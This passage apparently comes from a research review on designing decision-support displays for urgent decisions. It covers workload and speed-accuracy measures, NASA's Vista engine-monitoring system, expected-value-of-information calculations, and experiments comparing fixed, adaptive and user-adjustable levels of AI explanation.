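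Researchers disagree about whether these scores remove the effect of caution. Vandierendonck (2021), in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures*, simulated people who became more or less cautious and found that every combined score changed, except in an artificial case where gains in speed exactly balanced losses in accuracy. Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022), in *Same same but different*, attribute this result to mistakes in the simulations and analysis. They used the drift-diffusion model to simulate 1,000 experiments in which only caution differed between two conditions. BIS differed significantly between the conditions in 6.7 percent of the experiments, close to the 5 percent expected by chance, and LISAS did in 85 percent.

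The result supports BIS, but under favorable conditions. The simulated people differed mainly in caution, so the spreads of time and accuracy closely matched the speed-accuracy tradeoff that BIS is meant to cancel. Real people also differ in skill, which could make the match worse. Canceling the effect of caution helps show whether a display gives people better information, but it can also hide whether the display makes them dangerously hasty, which a designer needs to know.

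With several scores available, researchers can also choose one after seeing the data. *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search* reports that its researchers planned to use the rate correct score but switched to BIS because of that score's limitations. They also published the analysis using the original measure, so readers can check whether the switch affected the results.

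### Ratings of workload

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, asks people to rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the original version, they also compare the six in pairs and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, so if *w* is the number of times a person chooses an item and *r* is its rating, the overall score is

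$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + \cdots + w_6r_6}{15}.$$

The unweighted form of the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire, is often called the Raw TLX and is the average of six ratings. Pilots in *Effects of MRI-Navigated Intermittent Theta Burst Stimulation on Task Performance, Subjective Workload*, a flight simulator experiment, needed about 30 seconds to complete it. *Examining Mental Workload Relating to Digital Health Technologies in Health Care*, a review of 25 studies, cites evidence that leaving out the weights does not make the questionnaire less sensitive.

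The two versions can still give very different scores. Suppose someone rates mental demand at 80, time pressure at 70 and the other four scales at 20. The unweighted score is 38. If they choose mental demand in five of the comparisons and time pressure in four, the weighted score is 53. Comparing scores between studies that used different versions is therefore a mistake. Reporting the six ratings separately also helps when testing a display, because physical demand will hardly change and a countdown can raise the time pressure rating whatever the display shows.

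### Secondary tasks, eyes and pupils

A secondary task, such as answering buzzes in White and colleagues' experiment with programmers, measures how much attention a person has to spare. It can reveal a burden that ratings miss, but it also takes attention, so it can slow the decisions being timed.

Eye tracking shows what people look at and for how long. A long look at an explanation may mean that it is useful, confusing or just long, so researchers need to combine eye tracking with a test of understanding. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light, and a display with more detail may be brighter or darker. Vogl and colleagues accounted for this by measuring the aviators' pupils at rest in front of both versions of the screen. During the tasks, pupils widened from their resting size by about 9 percent without the extra panel and 6 percent with it, but the difference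 was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Measures of cognitive load often disagree with each other and with measures of performance. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, describe a study in which workload ratings were largely unrelated to readings from five kinds of physiological sensor. They also compared workload ratings with performance on a range of demanding tasks. People who reported a higher workload performed significantly worse in only four of ten comparisons.

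Poor measurement explains part of this, but Matthews and colleagues doubt that it explains everything. Someone can keep their accuracy steady by working harder, which raises their workload. On a very easy or very hard task, extra effort may make no difference to performance. Ratings also reflect how people see their own effort and success, which may be only loosely related to their physical responses. "Cognitive load" may therefore refer to several different things.

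A practical response is to choose the measure that best predicts problems on the job. An emergency responder has to notice radio calls while reading a display, so missed calls are a more relevant measure than pupil size. Crews' ratings may be more informative about whether they will be willing to use the display through a long shift.

### Faults that make results hard to interpret

Many experiments change the form of the information along with the amount. Wang's most detailed map used lines where the others used rings or shading. The extra panel in Vogl and colleagues' experiment also gave aviators new controls over how the automation made decisions, so its effects may not come from the information at all. Marusich and colleagues kept their three kinds of explanation roughly equal in length, but the most persuasive ones also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may be what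 slowed people down.

When the same people try several conditions, habits from one can carry over to the next. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, the faster pace of timed shifts carried over to untimed ones. People who saw the advice first took an average of 48 seconds in the untimed shifts, compared with 76 seconds for those in the second experiment who never saw a timer. Varying the order of conditions doesn't fully solve this problem, because working with a timer changes later untimed work more than untimed work changes later timed work.

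Vandierendonck recommends mixing conditions at random within a session, so that people can't settle into a different level of caution for each. This works well for comparing displays, provided that people don't learn something from one display that they can use with another, but less well for comparing timed with untimed work.

Modest effects are hard to detect in small samples. If people's scores have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, an experiment with separate groups needs roughly 390 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Swaroop and colleagues had about 46 per group. Measuring overreliance requires many decisions per person as well as many people, because someone who makes 20 decisions with an AI that is right 90 percent of the time sees only about two errors.

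*Participants' Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Behavior in High-Stress Situations in Simulator Studies* (Usai, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtual warehouse experiment with several faults. Eight people collected objects without warnings, then with a red flash and a beep whenever they left a marked path, then without warnings again. Time off the path barely changed when the warnings came on (19.9 to 18.6 seconds) but fell to 11.8 seconds after they went off. Of the three comparisons between rounds, only this last drop was significant (p = .048). It would not remain significant after correcting for three comparisons, and practice could explain it because everyone did the rounds in the same order.

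The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to find an effect by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Marusich and colleagues announced their predictions about accuracy, reliance and confidence in advance, but not about response time. The finding that decisions were slower with extremely persuasive explanations is therefore tentative and worth following up.

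Most of these tasks also lack real urgency. One participant in the warehouse knew the beep meant they had left the path, but ignored it to finish faster. The experimenters had said they were measuring time, and leaving the path had no real consequences. People treating a patient or fighting a fire may heed such a warning even if it slows them down.

### A better experiment

A study of displays for search planners could separate most of these explanations. It would use four displays, each with a recommended segment and either a little or a lot of supporting detail, in words or in graphics. The words and graphics would contain the same facts. Each planner would see only words or only graphics, but the amount of detail would vary at random from case to case. Comparing the two amounts within each person would make the experiment more sensitive and keep planners from adopting a different level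 of caution for each. A smaller group would see only one amount of detail, to check whether people learn something from the detailed cases that they then use in the others.

After thorough practice, planners would answer when a tone sounded 5, 10, 20 or 40 seconds after the recommendation appeared. Plotting accuracy against time as a curve for each display would show whether detail helps only after a certain time. In a separate session, planners would answer whenever they were ready but lose points for every second of delay, at a rate that experienced search managers had set beforehand. This would show how much time people choose to take when both delay and mistakes are penalized.

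The AI would be wrong in 20 of every 100 cases, and the researchers would report how often planners corrected it and how often they rejected good advice. Some planners would work without AI, to show how many of the same mistakes people make alone. In a random half of the cases, planners would also respond to radio calls, so the researchers could measure spare attention and how much the calls slow people down. Planners would rate their workload before learning their scores.

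*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals the AI's prediction and its explanation in separate stages to isolate the effect of each. A study could also do this for some participants, but it would need a comparison group that gets the same extra time without the explanation, because people may improve just by having another chance to think.

The researchers would choose one main comparison in advance, such as the share of AI errors that planners correct within 10 seconds, and recruit enough people to detect a meaningful difference. Students could take part in the full version. Because professional planners are harder to recruit, they could test only the two most promising displays, in a realistic exercise with incomplete reports, interruptions and a team waiting to leave.

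## Can a system calculate which details are worth showing?

A system can calculate the value of a detail if it has a good enough model of the decision. The detail is worth showing if it would lead the person to a better action and the improvement outweighs the harm done while they read. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, developed a method of calculating this for engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. The method's main weakness is that a system able to do this calculation has already worked out which action is best, and could recommend it instead.

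### The engineers' problem

The engineers worked at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston. They monitored two large engines, which the Shuttle fired for major maneuvers such as entering orbit, and several groups of smaller thrusters. Sensors on the Shuttle sent them pressures, temperatures, fuel quantities and valve positions.

If something looked wrong while a large engine was firing, an engineer had to decide whether to continue, stop or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing with a failing engine could destroy the Shuttle. Stopping the engine before the Shuttle reached the right speed could force it to ditch in the ocean or miss its chance to return to Earth. Sensors also failed, so an alarming reading did not always mean the engine was at fault.

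The main screen showed data on all the engines at once, and engineers had to open other screens full of numbers to see trends. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*, Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues call the main screen cluttered and say the amount of data could become a burden in a crisis, especially for new team members.

### Panels that expanded when a fault became likely

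The Vista project began in 1991 to reduce this burden. Its first prototype gave each group of engines a panel in a fixed place on the screen. A probabilistic model combined the sensor readings, allowed for sensor failures, and estimated how likely each fault was. When the probability that an engine was normal fell below a threshold, that engine's panel expanded from a summary to more detailed data. The prototype also ranked the possible faults by likelihood and, separately, by the expected harm from delay. In the second ranking, an unlikely fault that could quickly destroy an engine might come above a more likely one that could wait.

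A second version, Vista-II, went into service in 1993. *Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, reports that Vista-II replaced a short summary of possible faults with a full list when any fault became likely enough. Engineers could set this threshold and open any display by hand. Vista-II also ranked four actions (continue, stop, and two ways of switching to a backup), but left the decision to the engineer. It could freeze its estimates once a fault seemed very likely, because some faults produced a clear pattern at first and later looked like something else.

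None of this relied on calculating the value of each detail. By 1995, only a prototype of the next version, Vista-III, calculated these values, which it used to highlight important data in color. Horvitz and Barry were still exploring whether the calculation could also control the panels or bring up extra data. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista, but don't compare how quickly or accurately engineers decided with and without it.

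### Scoring a detail by the action it changes

Horvitz and Barry's basic measure is the expected value of revealed information. The system already has all the sensor data and only needs to decide how much to show. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the best action using all the data.
2. Find the action a person would choose using only the data on display, assuming for now that they reason perfectly.
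3. Score both actions using the probabilities that come from all the data.

The difference between the two scores is the value of revealing everything else. For a smaller addition, the system compares the action a person would choose with it and the action they would choose without it. If *E* is the data already on display and *e* is the addition, the value is

$$\text{EVRI} = U(A_{E+e}) - U(A_E),$$

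where *A* is the action that each set of data leads to and *U* is how much that action is worth on average, given all the data.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer must either halt an engine or let it continue.

| Action | Worth if there is a fault | Worth if there is no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 80 | 50 |
| Continue | 0 | 100 |

Based on the core data on the main panel, the chance of a fault is 30 percent. Halting is then worth 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50 = 59 points and continuing is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70, so the engineer continues. Based on all the data, the chance is 80 percent, which makes halting worth 74 points and continuing worth 20. Showing the rest of the data leads the engineer to halt instead of continue, which gains 54 points.

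If the rest of the data instead lowered the chance of a fault to 10 percent, the engineer would continue with or without that data, so showing it would be worth nothing. Showing it would also be worth nothing if the chance of a fault was 50 percent based on the core data and 95 percent based on all the data. The engineer would be much more certain of a fault after seeing the rest, but would halt either way.

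With these numbers, the best action changes when the chance of a fault passes about 38 percent, so extra data are valuable only if they move the engineer's estimate across that threshold. A panel that expands when a fault becomes likely, as Vista's did, can therefore open when the details no longer matter or stay closed when they do. If it opened at 50 percent, for example, it would still be closed at 45 percent, when the engineer should already halt.

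Showing only some of the data can also do harm. Suppose the core data put the chance of a fault at 50 percent, so the engineer would halt. Adding one extra reading lowers the estimate to 30 percent, but all the data together raise it to 80 percent. Showing only that extra reading would lead the engineer to continue, at a loss of 54 points.

The system therefore has to evaluate combinations of readings, and 20 optional readings have more than a million combinations. Horvitz and Barry suggest testing readings one at a time or in ready-made groups. Both methods are much faster, but testing readings one at a time can miss those that matter only together.

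### Subtracting the time it takes to read

The next step is to subtract the harm done by delay, which gives the net value. Suppose that if there is a fault, halting loses 2 points of its worth for every second the engineer spends reading. There is an 80 percent chance of a fault, so each second costs 1.6 points on average. After *t* seconds of reading, the net value of revealing the rest of the data is

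$$54 - 1.6t.$$

If reading takes 10 seconds, the engineer still gains 38 points. After about 34 seconds, the engineer gains nothing, because by then halting is worth no more than continuing.

Reading details that don't change the action can only do harm. In the case where the details raise the chance of a fault from 50 to 95 percent, the engineer would have halted without them, so taking 10 seconds to read them loses 19 points.

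The harm from each second of delay is often hard to judge, but a designer can calculate how great it would have to be before the details were not worth reading. If the extra data take 15 seconds to read, they are worth showing unless each second of delay loses more than 4.5 points when there is a fault. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI agents that interrupt people with questions. It subtracts a penalty for the user's attention, including the effort of reading, from the agent's task score, and reports how heavily attention would have to be weighted for the benefit to disappear.

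### Replacing the ideal reader with a real one

So far, the engineer has reasoned perfectly. For less expert users, Horvitz and Barry propose a second measure, the expected value of displayed information. It replaces the perfect choice with the probability that a real user would choose each action:

$$\text{EVDI} = \sum_A P(A \mid E+e)\,U(A, t_{E+e}) - \sum_A P(A \mid E)\,U(A, t_E).$$

Here *P* is the probability that the user chooses action *A* after seeing the data, and *t* is the time they take to read it.

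Suppose a trainee would halt 20 percent of the time after seeing the core data, and 70 percent of the time after seeing everything. Ignoring reading time, the extra data are worth 27 points to the trainee, half as much as to a perfect reasoner. If the trainee needs 30 seconds to read them, the trainee ends up about 7 points worse off. An expert who reads them in 15 seconds and then halts gains 30 points. The system should therefore open the panel only for the expert, even though the trainee knows less.

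To build such a model, Horvitz and Barry asked engineers' trainers to adapt Vista's own model of the engines. The trainers removed distinctions that a trainee wouldn't make and adjusted the probabilities. The resulting model estimated what a trainee would believe, but not what the trainee would do. To predict actions, Horvitz and Barry explored assuming either that trainees choose whatever seems best to them, or only that they are more likely to choose an action the better it seems. Only experts made live decisions about the Shuttle, so Horvitz and Barry considered the simpler measure more suitable for Mission Control and the second measure more promising for training.

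In *Optimal nudging*, Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) tested a related idea with 150 people recruited online, who chose repeatedly among six gambles. Some of the possible payoffs started out hidden, and participants paid up to four points to see each one. On every trial, the researchers reduced the price of seeing a few payoffs by a total of six points. They chose these payoffs either at random or with a model of someone who looks at a payoff only if it seems worth the price.

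After subtracting the points they spent on looking, people earned an average of 89.7 points when the model chose the discounts and 81.6 when the discounts were chosen at random. They also spent less on looking (3.5 points compared with 4.0). The model helped people make better choices with less effort, even though it described them only roughly. But the researchers could see exactly what each participant looked at and how many points they spent on it, and it is much harder to model someone who scans a screen and thinks silently.

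### The model and the reading times have to be right

The calculation can be badly wrong if the system's model is wrong. Suppose a broken sensor leads the system to estimate an 80 percent chance of a fault when the true chance is 10 percent. The system calculates that showing the data gains 54 points. An engineer who accepts the data at face value will halt instead of continuing. At the true probability, halting is worth 53 points and continuing is worth 90, so showing the data actually loses 37 points.

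Even with a good model, people may worry that the system has left out something important. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to replace an old software system. The new one fails less often overall, but more of its failures are major. The display can combine "exceeds target" and "meets target" without changing the best decision, but if it also combines minor and major failures, the new system wrongly looks better.

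Hudson and colleagues prove that no general scheme of rewards can make a single AI agent reliably provide the simplest information that is still sufficient. Sometimes no detail is needed, and a person who receives none can't tell whether the agent omitted something important. They propose using two agents instead. The first proposes a simple set of information, and the second can add detail. If the addition changes the decision, the second agent gains and the first loses, so the first has a reason to include any detail that would change the decision.

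In one test, an AI model trained this way revealed an average of only 35 of the 784 pixels in each image of a handwritten digit, and an AI judge identified more than 98 percent of the digits. In another, the AI model Claude Opus 5 chose tests to help a weaker model decide which of two programs was better. It gave nearly 14 tests on average when the researchers just asked for them. When the instructions described the rewards, it gave fewer tests and the weaker model judged more accurately. But all the judges were AI models, so these results don't show how quickly a person could use the information. Two agents built from the same model may also overlook the same thing.

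Reading times are uncertain too. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) chooses how many recommendations to show by assuming that the effort of searching them rises with the logarithm of their number, so going from 5 options to 10 adds as much effort as going from 10 to 20. However, *Beyond Labels* (2026) measured how long people took to pick a word from a set and found that a straight line fitted the times significantly better than a logarithm. On a straight line, going from 10 options to 20 adds twice as much time as going from 5 to 10, so a system that assumes a logarithm may show too many options.

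People also skim, as Kim and colleagues' participants probably did with the longer explanations, so a system has to predict which parts of a display people will read, as well as how fast. *Simulation-based Optimization for Augmented Reading* (2026) proposes using models of readers with limited time and attention to choose how to present a text.

### Why not just recommend the best action?

Calculating which details to show is arguably an indirect way of giving a recommendation, because Horvitz and Barry's system has to find the best action before it can score a display. If its model is right and the engineer trusts it, displaying the word "halt" would gain nearly all of the 54 points and take about a second to read. Callaway and colleagues' program had all the payoffs, so it could also have recommended the best gamble.

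The best argument for showing details instead of only a recommendation is that experts may know something the model leaves out. An engineer might remember that a pressure sensor gave false readings earlier in the mission. To use that knowledge, the engineer would need to see that a recommendation to halt depended on that sensor. Horvitz and Barry accepted that their models might be incomplete, and they wanted future systems to detect when a person was likely to have deeper insight. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, also argue for showing selected facts instead of a recommendation, because people can check the facts and combine them with what they know.

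Some evidence suggests that experts do have such knowledge. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists' reports on chest X-rays with predictions from five AI models. It estimated how well the best possible use of each source could predict the results of two blood tests. For every model, the reports and the predictions each contained useful information that the other lacked. These estimates show how much combining the two could help, but not that radiologists would achieve that gain.

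The reply also exposes a gap in the original calculation. Horvitz and Barry's basic measure assigns no value to a detail that leaves the model's preferred action unchanged. That includes any detail that would help an engineer discover that the model is wrong, and helping engineers discover this is one of the main reasons to show detail.

In the case where all the data put the chance of a fault at 10 percent, the measure gives the hidden data no value. But suppose that in 1 of every 20 such cases, the engineer knows something that, combined with the hidden data, would raise the chance to 80 percent. Showing the data would then be worth an average of 54 ÷ 20 = 2.7 points, before subtracting reading time. To include this in the calculation, a designer has to estimate how often engineers know something relevant that the model's data doesn't include. That estimate can't come from the model, so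 it has to come from records of people's decisions and the outcomes.

### Learning from people's past decisions

Some newer methods do use such records. Guo and colleagues first estimate the best result achievable from people's past decisions alone, then the best result achievable from those decisions plus the new information. The difference is the value of the new information that people are not already using. A detail people already take into account scores close to zero, however important it is.

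They tested this measure with 421 people, who each estimated the prices of 12 houses from six features and then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers hid the names of two features, calling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that one of the two AI models could use information that people couldn't interpret. One group saw only the prediction. A second group also saw how many dollars each feature added to or subtracted from it, and a third saw these figures with highlights on the features that gave the AI information people tended to miss.

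With the AI that could use the disguised features, people's average error fell by 6.0 percentage points when they saw only the prediction, 5.9 points with the dollar figures alone, and 6.9 points with the highlights. Ordinary explanations therefore added nothing measurable, while the highlights brought a small improvement.

The highlights did not help with the other AI, which was about equally accurate but lacked the disguised features. With highlights, people's error fell by 5.3 points, less than the average of 6.0 for that AI across all three groups. Highlighting may be useful only when the AI has information that people lack. The researchers created this gap in people's knowledge themselves, and they measured accuracy but not time.

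In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how likely people are to decide badly with and without some extra information. Their system reveals the information only if the expected improvement is above a threshold. This partly avoids the circularity, because the system can learn that information helps people in a certain kind of case without having to identify the right decision. On benchmark datasets, revealing information selectively worked better than always or never revealing it. In two studies with people, letting the system choose when to reveal information could lead to better decisions than letting people choose, but the advantage depended on the task.

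A simulation by Guo and Spiess produced a more striking but less realistic result. It used data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis to simulate a reader estimating each home's price and other features. The reader's error score was 1 with no information, 0.24 with all 43 features other than the price, and 0.16 with the ten features that an algorithm picked as most helpful for each home. When the reader saw the same ten features for every home, the score was 0.39.

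Readers did better with less information partly because the algorithm selecting it had the actual price. It could choose features that led the reader toward the right answer and leave out ones that led away from it. A system can't select details this well without the answer, and if it had the answer, it could just display it.

The simulated reader also took the selected features at face value, without asking why the algorithm had chosen them. Real users may draw conclusions from what is missing. An engineer who knows that a panel expands only when a fault is likely will infer from a small panel that a fault is unlikely. Guo and Spiess show that a selection designed for people who make such inferences can work very badly for those who don't. They recommend designing for readers who take the details at face value, which is also much easier to compute.

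## Should the system or the user change the level of detail?

To work out which details are worth showing in each case, designers need a good model of the decision, and most don't have one. They can instead build a fixed display, which shows the same level of detail in every case; an adaptive display, where the system changes the level; or an adaptable display, where the user changes it. In the experiments below, neither adaptive nor adaptable displays clearly led to better decisions than a good fixed display.

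| Policy | Time | Attention | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The user reads or skips the same material in every case | None goes to choosing a level | High, because everything stays where it was |
| Adaptive | Saves reading if the system guesses well, but users may have to search for an item after a change | The user has to notice each change and make sense of it | Low, unless the rule is simple |
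| Adaptable | Saves reading, but deciding whether to look and opening the detail take time | The user has to judge whether they need more | High, because nothing changes until the user asks |

Predictability matters most in an emergency, when people rely on habit to know where to look. NASA's Vista system made its display more predictable by keeping each engine's panel in the same place when it expanded.

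### A display that followed people's trust

Wang tested an adaptive display in the second study of the search and rescue dissertation. Each of the 38 participants ran four simulated drone searches. Flying low gives clearer pictures but takes longer, so the system recommended a height based on the terrain and on where the lost person was likely to be. When the drone reported an object, the participant could spend points on a closer look before deciding whether it was the lost person, a clue or neither.

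Three of the displays were fixed. The least detailed showed the familiar rings and the drone's path. The middle one showed shaded segments and terrain, and colored the path to show how these affected the height. The most detailed used a heat map and added cones where the terrain or the probabilities had changed the height.

The fourth display switched among these three. Participants rated their trust in the recommended path after each trial, and the system then applied this rule:

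1. Start with the least detailed display and aim to add detail.
2. If trust has risen, leave the display alone.
3. If trust is stable, meaning that the last rating is within 5 points of the average of the last three, add detail.
4. If trust is stable and the display is already the most detailed one, start removing detail. Then keep the least detailed display until trust falls.
5. If trust has fallen, reverse direction.

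If the rule waits for three ratings, someone whose trust never changed would see the least detailed display for three trials, the middle one for the fourth and the most detailed one for the fifth. The system would then remove the detail again. Wang reasons that people need detail while they are learning how a system works, but can manage with less once they trust it.

| Display | Trust after the search (out of 7) | Average trust after each trial | Workload (out of 7) | Standardized points score |
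|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least detailed | 4.76 | 60.1 | 2.95 | −0.88 |
| Middle | 4.83 | 53.2 | 3.01 | −0.86 |
| Most detailed | 5.45 | 65.7 | 3.00 | −0.81 |
| Adaptive | 5.02 | 65.2 | 2.95 | −0.78 |

After each search, participants trusted the most detailed display significantly more than any of the others, including the adaptive one. In the ratings after each trial, trust in the adaptive display came very close to trust in the most detailed one. Wang concludes that an adaptive display can build trust about as quickly without always showing everything. But trust in the adaptive display was not significantly higher than trust in the rings on either measure, so the rings might have done nearly as well. Wang's fitted curves for how quickly trust grew explain at most 17 percent of the variation in the ratings.

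Workload, points and the share of recommendations that people followed did not differ significantly among the four displays. The study can't show whether adapting the display makes urgent decisions faster, because it didn't measure response times. The points reflected how long the chosen actions would take, not how long people took to choose them.

The amount of detail mattered less than how well it suited the task. Participants trusted the middle display least from trial to trial, and six called it confusing. A similar map had suited Wang's first study, where participants chose segments to search. In this study, the drone flew a continuous path, which the segments did little to explain. Preferences also differed. Ten of the 38 participants liked the rings best, mainly because they were simple, while seven found them the least effective.

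### Is trust the right signal?

For an urgent task, more trust is useful only if it leads to better or faster decisions. In Wang's study, trust and points were weakly correlated (.26), and the correlation may exist partly because people trusted the system more after a successful search.

The rule could also do harm if the system became less reliable. Suppose fog set in after a user's trust had settled, and the drone began to miss things. The user might then be looking at the rings, which show little about what the system is doing. The rule would add detail only after the user had noticed a problem and lost some trust.

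*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) takes the opposite approach and lets the system add detail when a person seems too trusting. In a simulated mission, people searched 15 buildings for gunmen with advice from a robot that was right 70 percent of the time. Searching a building took 3 seconds in light armor and 7 in heavy armor, but anyone wearing light armor who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds. The least detailed display showed the robot's finding and the armor it recommended. The middle one added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed, and the most detailed one also included seven thermal images of the building.

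The system never asks people how they feel. It estimates their trust from whether they follow the advice, and their workload from how quickly they respond. It then chooses the display with the highest expected value of

$$R = \zeta R_{\text{decision}} + (1-\zeta)R_{\text{time}},$$

where the two rewards penalize bad decisions and slow responses, and *ζ* sets how much the designer cares about each. With *ζ* at 0.5, the system never shows the images, because they slow people down too much. At 0.91 or 0.95, it shows them when the person very probably trusts the robot.

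Akash and colleagues built the model from the behavior of 196 people and tested it on two more groups, of 100 and 97. Among the fixed displays, the most detailed one led to the best decisions but slower responses than the other two. The adaptive versions fell between the least and most detailed displays in both decision quality and speed. With *ζ* at 0.91, people decided better than with the fixed middle display, but more slowly.

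A designer can therefore use *ζ* to choose a point on the speed–accuracy tradeoff. But a display that switched at random would probably also fall between the two extremes. To show that estimating trust and workload helps, an experiment would have to compare the adaptive display with one that showed the images just as often, but at random.

A simpler rule, showing the images only when the robot recommends light armor, might capture much of the benefit without requiring the system to estimate anyone's trust. Gunmen were in half of the buildings, so when the robot recommended light armor, a person who followed the advice lost 9 seconds on average (3 + 0.3 × 20), while someone who always knew whether gunmen were inside would lose only 4.2. When the robot recommended heavy armor, the average losses were 7 and 5.8 seconds. The images could therefore save up to 4.8 seconds after a light-armor recommendation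 but only 1.2 after a heavy-armor one, before subtracting the time to study them.

### Letting the user choose

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose how much detail they saw in the drone task described earlier. The adviser was right 80 percent of the time. The researchers expected people who asked for detail to study it more carefully and so catch more of the adviser's mistakes.

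In the first experiment, 73 students looked over each mission for 6 seconds, rated its difficulty, and then had up to 24 seconds to choose a vehicle. For 50 missions they picked the level of detail themselves, and for another 100 the experimenters set it. When they had the choice, they picked the more detailed display 39 percent of the time. Twelve students never picked it and four always did.

They picked it for missions they found harder, rating these 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. But they picked it about equally often whether a mistake would cost them a larger or smaller part of their bonus (40 and 37 percent of the time).

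Students accepted good advice 92 percent of the time with the more detailed display, 88 percent with the less detailed display, and 91 percent when they could choose between the two. None of the three conditions made them better at rejecting bad advice, and decision times did not differ significantly. Students rated their workload higher after missions in which they had to choose.

The second experiment, with 88 students, had no preview. The less detailed display appeared first, and participants could click for more detail at any time during the 30 seconds they had. They clicked on 43 percent of missions, though 21 students never did. Participants made correct decisions faster with the fixed, more detailed display than with the fixed, less detailed one. When they could choose, their times did not differ significantly from either. Having the choice did not raise their workload this time, but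 it also did not improve their overall ability to tell good advice from bad.

Letting users choose the level of detail worked no better than a fixed level in either experiment. The more detailed display had only modest effects, so even choosing well could not have helped much. Tatasciore and colleagues also suggest that people may be poor judges of when they need detail. That would be a particular problem with AI errors, because a wrong recommendation can look reasonable in a case that seems easy. Someone who opens the details only when a case seems hard will miss such errors.

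An earlier experiment in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) looks more favorable to user control. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, people who could request information did so on 68 percent of trials. They decided faster, with similar accuracy and more trust, than people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order. But stepping through information this way is unusually slow, and people might have been just as fast with everything on one screen.

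### When is detail on request worth the click?

Suppose a detail takes *r* seconds to read, users open it in a share *p* of cases, and deciding whether to open it takes *c* seconds, including any click. Showing it every time takes *r* seconds per case, and showing it on request takes *c* + *pr*. The request therefore saves time only if

$$c < (1-p)r.$$

If people open a 10-second explanation 40 percent of the time, hiding it saves time as long as deciding whether to open it takes less than 6 seconds. For a 1-second explanation the limit is 0.6 seconds, so hiding it is hardly worthwhile. The formula also assumes that the detail adds time. In the drone task, more detail often made decisions faster, so hiding it could slow people down even if the click took no time.

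A smartwatch experiment illustrates the problem with hiding short explanations. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) had 44 people watch videos of everyday activities and accept or dismiss an AI's suggestions, such as opening a playlist. Some suggestions came with a paragraph of explanation, and others with a few words and icons for the person's goal, activity, object and location. An adaptive design showed this short version automatically when the AI's confidence was low and otherwise hid it behind a button.

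Compared with no explanation, the paragraph added about 4.6 seconds, the icons 1.9 seconds and the adaptive version 2.7 seconds. The AI had low confidence in half of the suggestions, so hiding the icons for the other half could have saved at most about 1 second on average, but there is no sign that it saved any time. Thirty of the 44 participants disliked the extra effort of using the adaptive version, though 15 found it quick and easy.

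The share of suggestions people accepted was 6 or 7 percentage points higher when the icons were always visible than in the other conditions. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether people were right to accept the suggestions, so the icons may have made people more persuadable instead of better informed.

When evidence takes longer to read, letting people choose what to see could save more time. With *Evaluative AI*, people choose which possible answers to examine, and the system shows evidence for and against them without recommending one. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people took 52 seconds per task with this design, 57 seconds with a recommendation and all the evidence, and 41 seconds with only a recommendation. The 5-second saving over the full display was not statistically significant, but the 11-second delay compared with the recommendation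 alone was.

Summary-first layouts apply the same idea to text: the answer comes first, with the reasons underneath or behind a link. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends this layout after observing that long blocks of text overwhelmed users under time pressure. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) proposes that an AI system prepare a full answer and let the user decide how much of it to open. The optional parts, it says, should deepen the current task instead of starting new ones. Both proposals are plausible, but neither paper includes a timed comparison of a layered answer with the same answer shown all at once.

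### Adjusting to workload, uncertainty or time left

The smartwatch display, which automatically adjusts its explanations to the AI's uncertainty, is one of the few newer designs of this kind that researchers have tested with people. Designs that respond to the user's workload are mostly proposals.

Margondai and Mouloua recommend giving explanations while a person feels in control and has not yet taken in much information, and withholding them when the person's mental resources run low. This policy beat constant and minimal detail, but only in their simulations. A real system would have to measure people's sense of control. One of their suggestions, having people rate it on a slider every 30 seconds, would seriously distract them in an emergency. Heart rate is another possible measure, but the emergency itself could raise it.

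*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on real conversations with chatbots to argue that a system should adjust the length and density of its answers together. An instruction to be brief can remove the material that makes an unfamiliar topic understandable, while an instruction to be thorough can produce an answer that is both long and dense. The paper suggests breaking up the task or asking which part is unclear. It presents these ideas as hypotheses to test. A clarifying question would also take time that a responder may not have.

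Predicting when a person will make a mistake, as Giacchetta and colleagues' system does, may be more useful than estimating trust or workload.

None of the adaptive displays tested here responded to the time left before a deadline, although a system can often measure time more easily than it can measure trust. Such a display would need an estimate of how long each detail takes to read, and would need to stop offering details that the user doesn't have time to finish.

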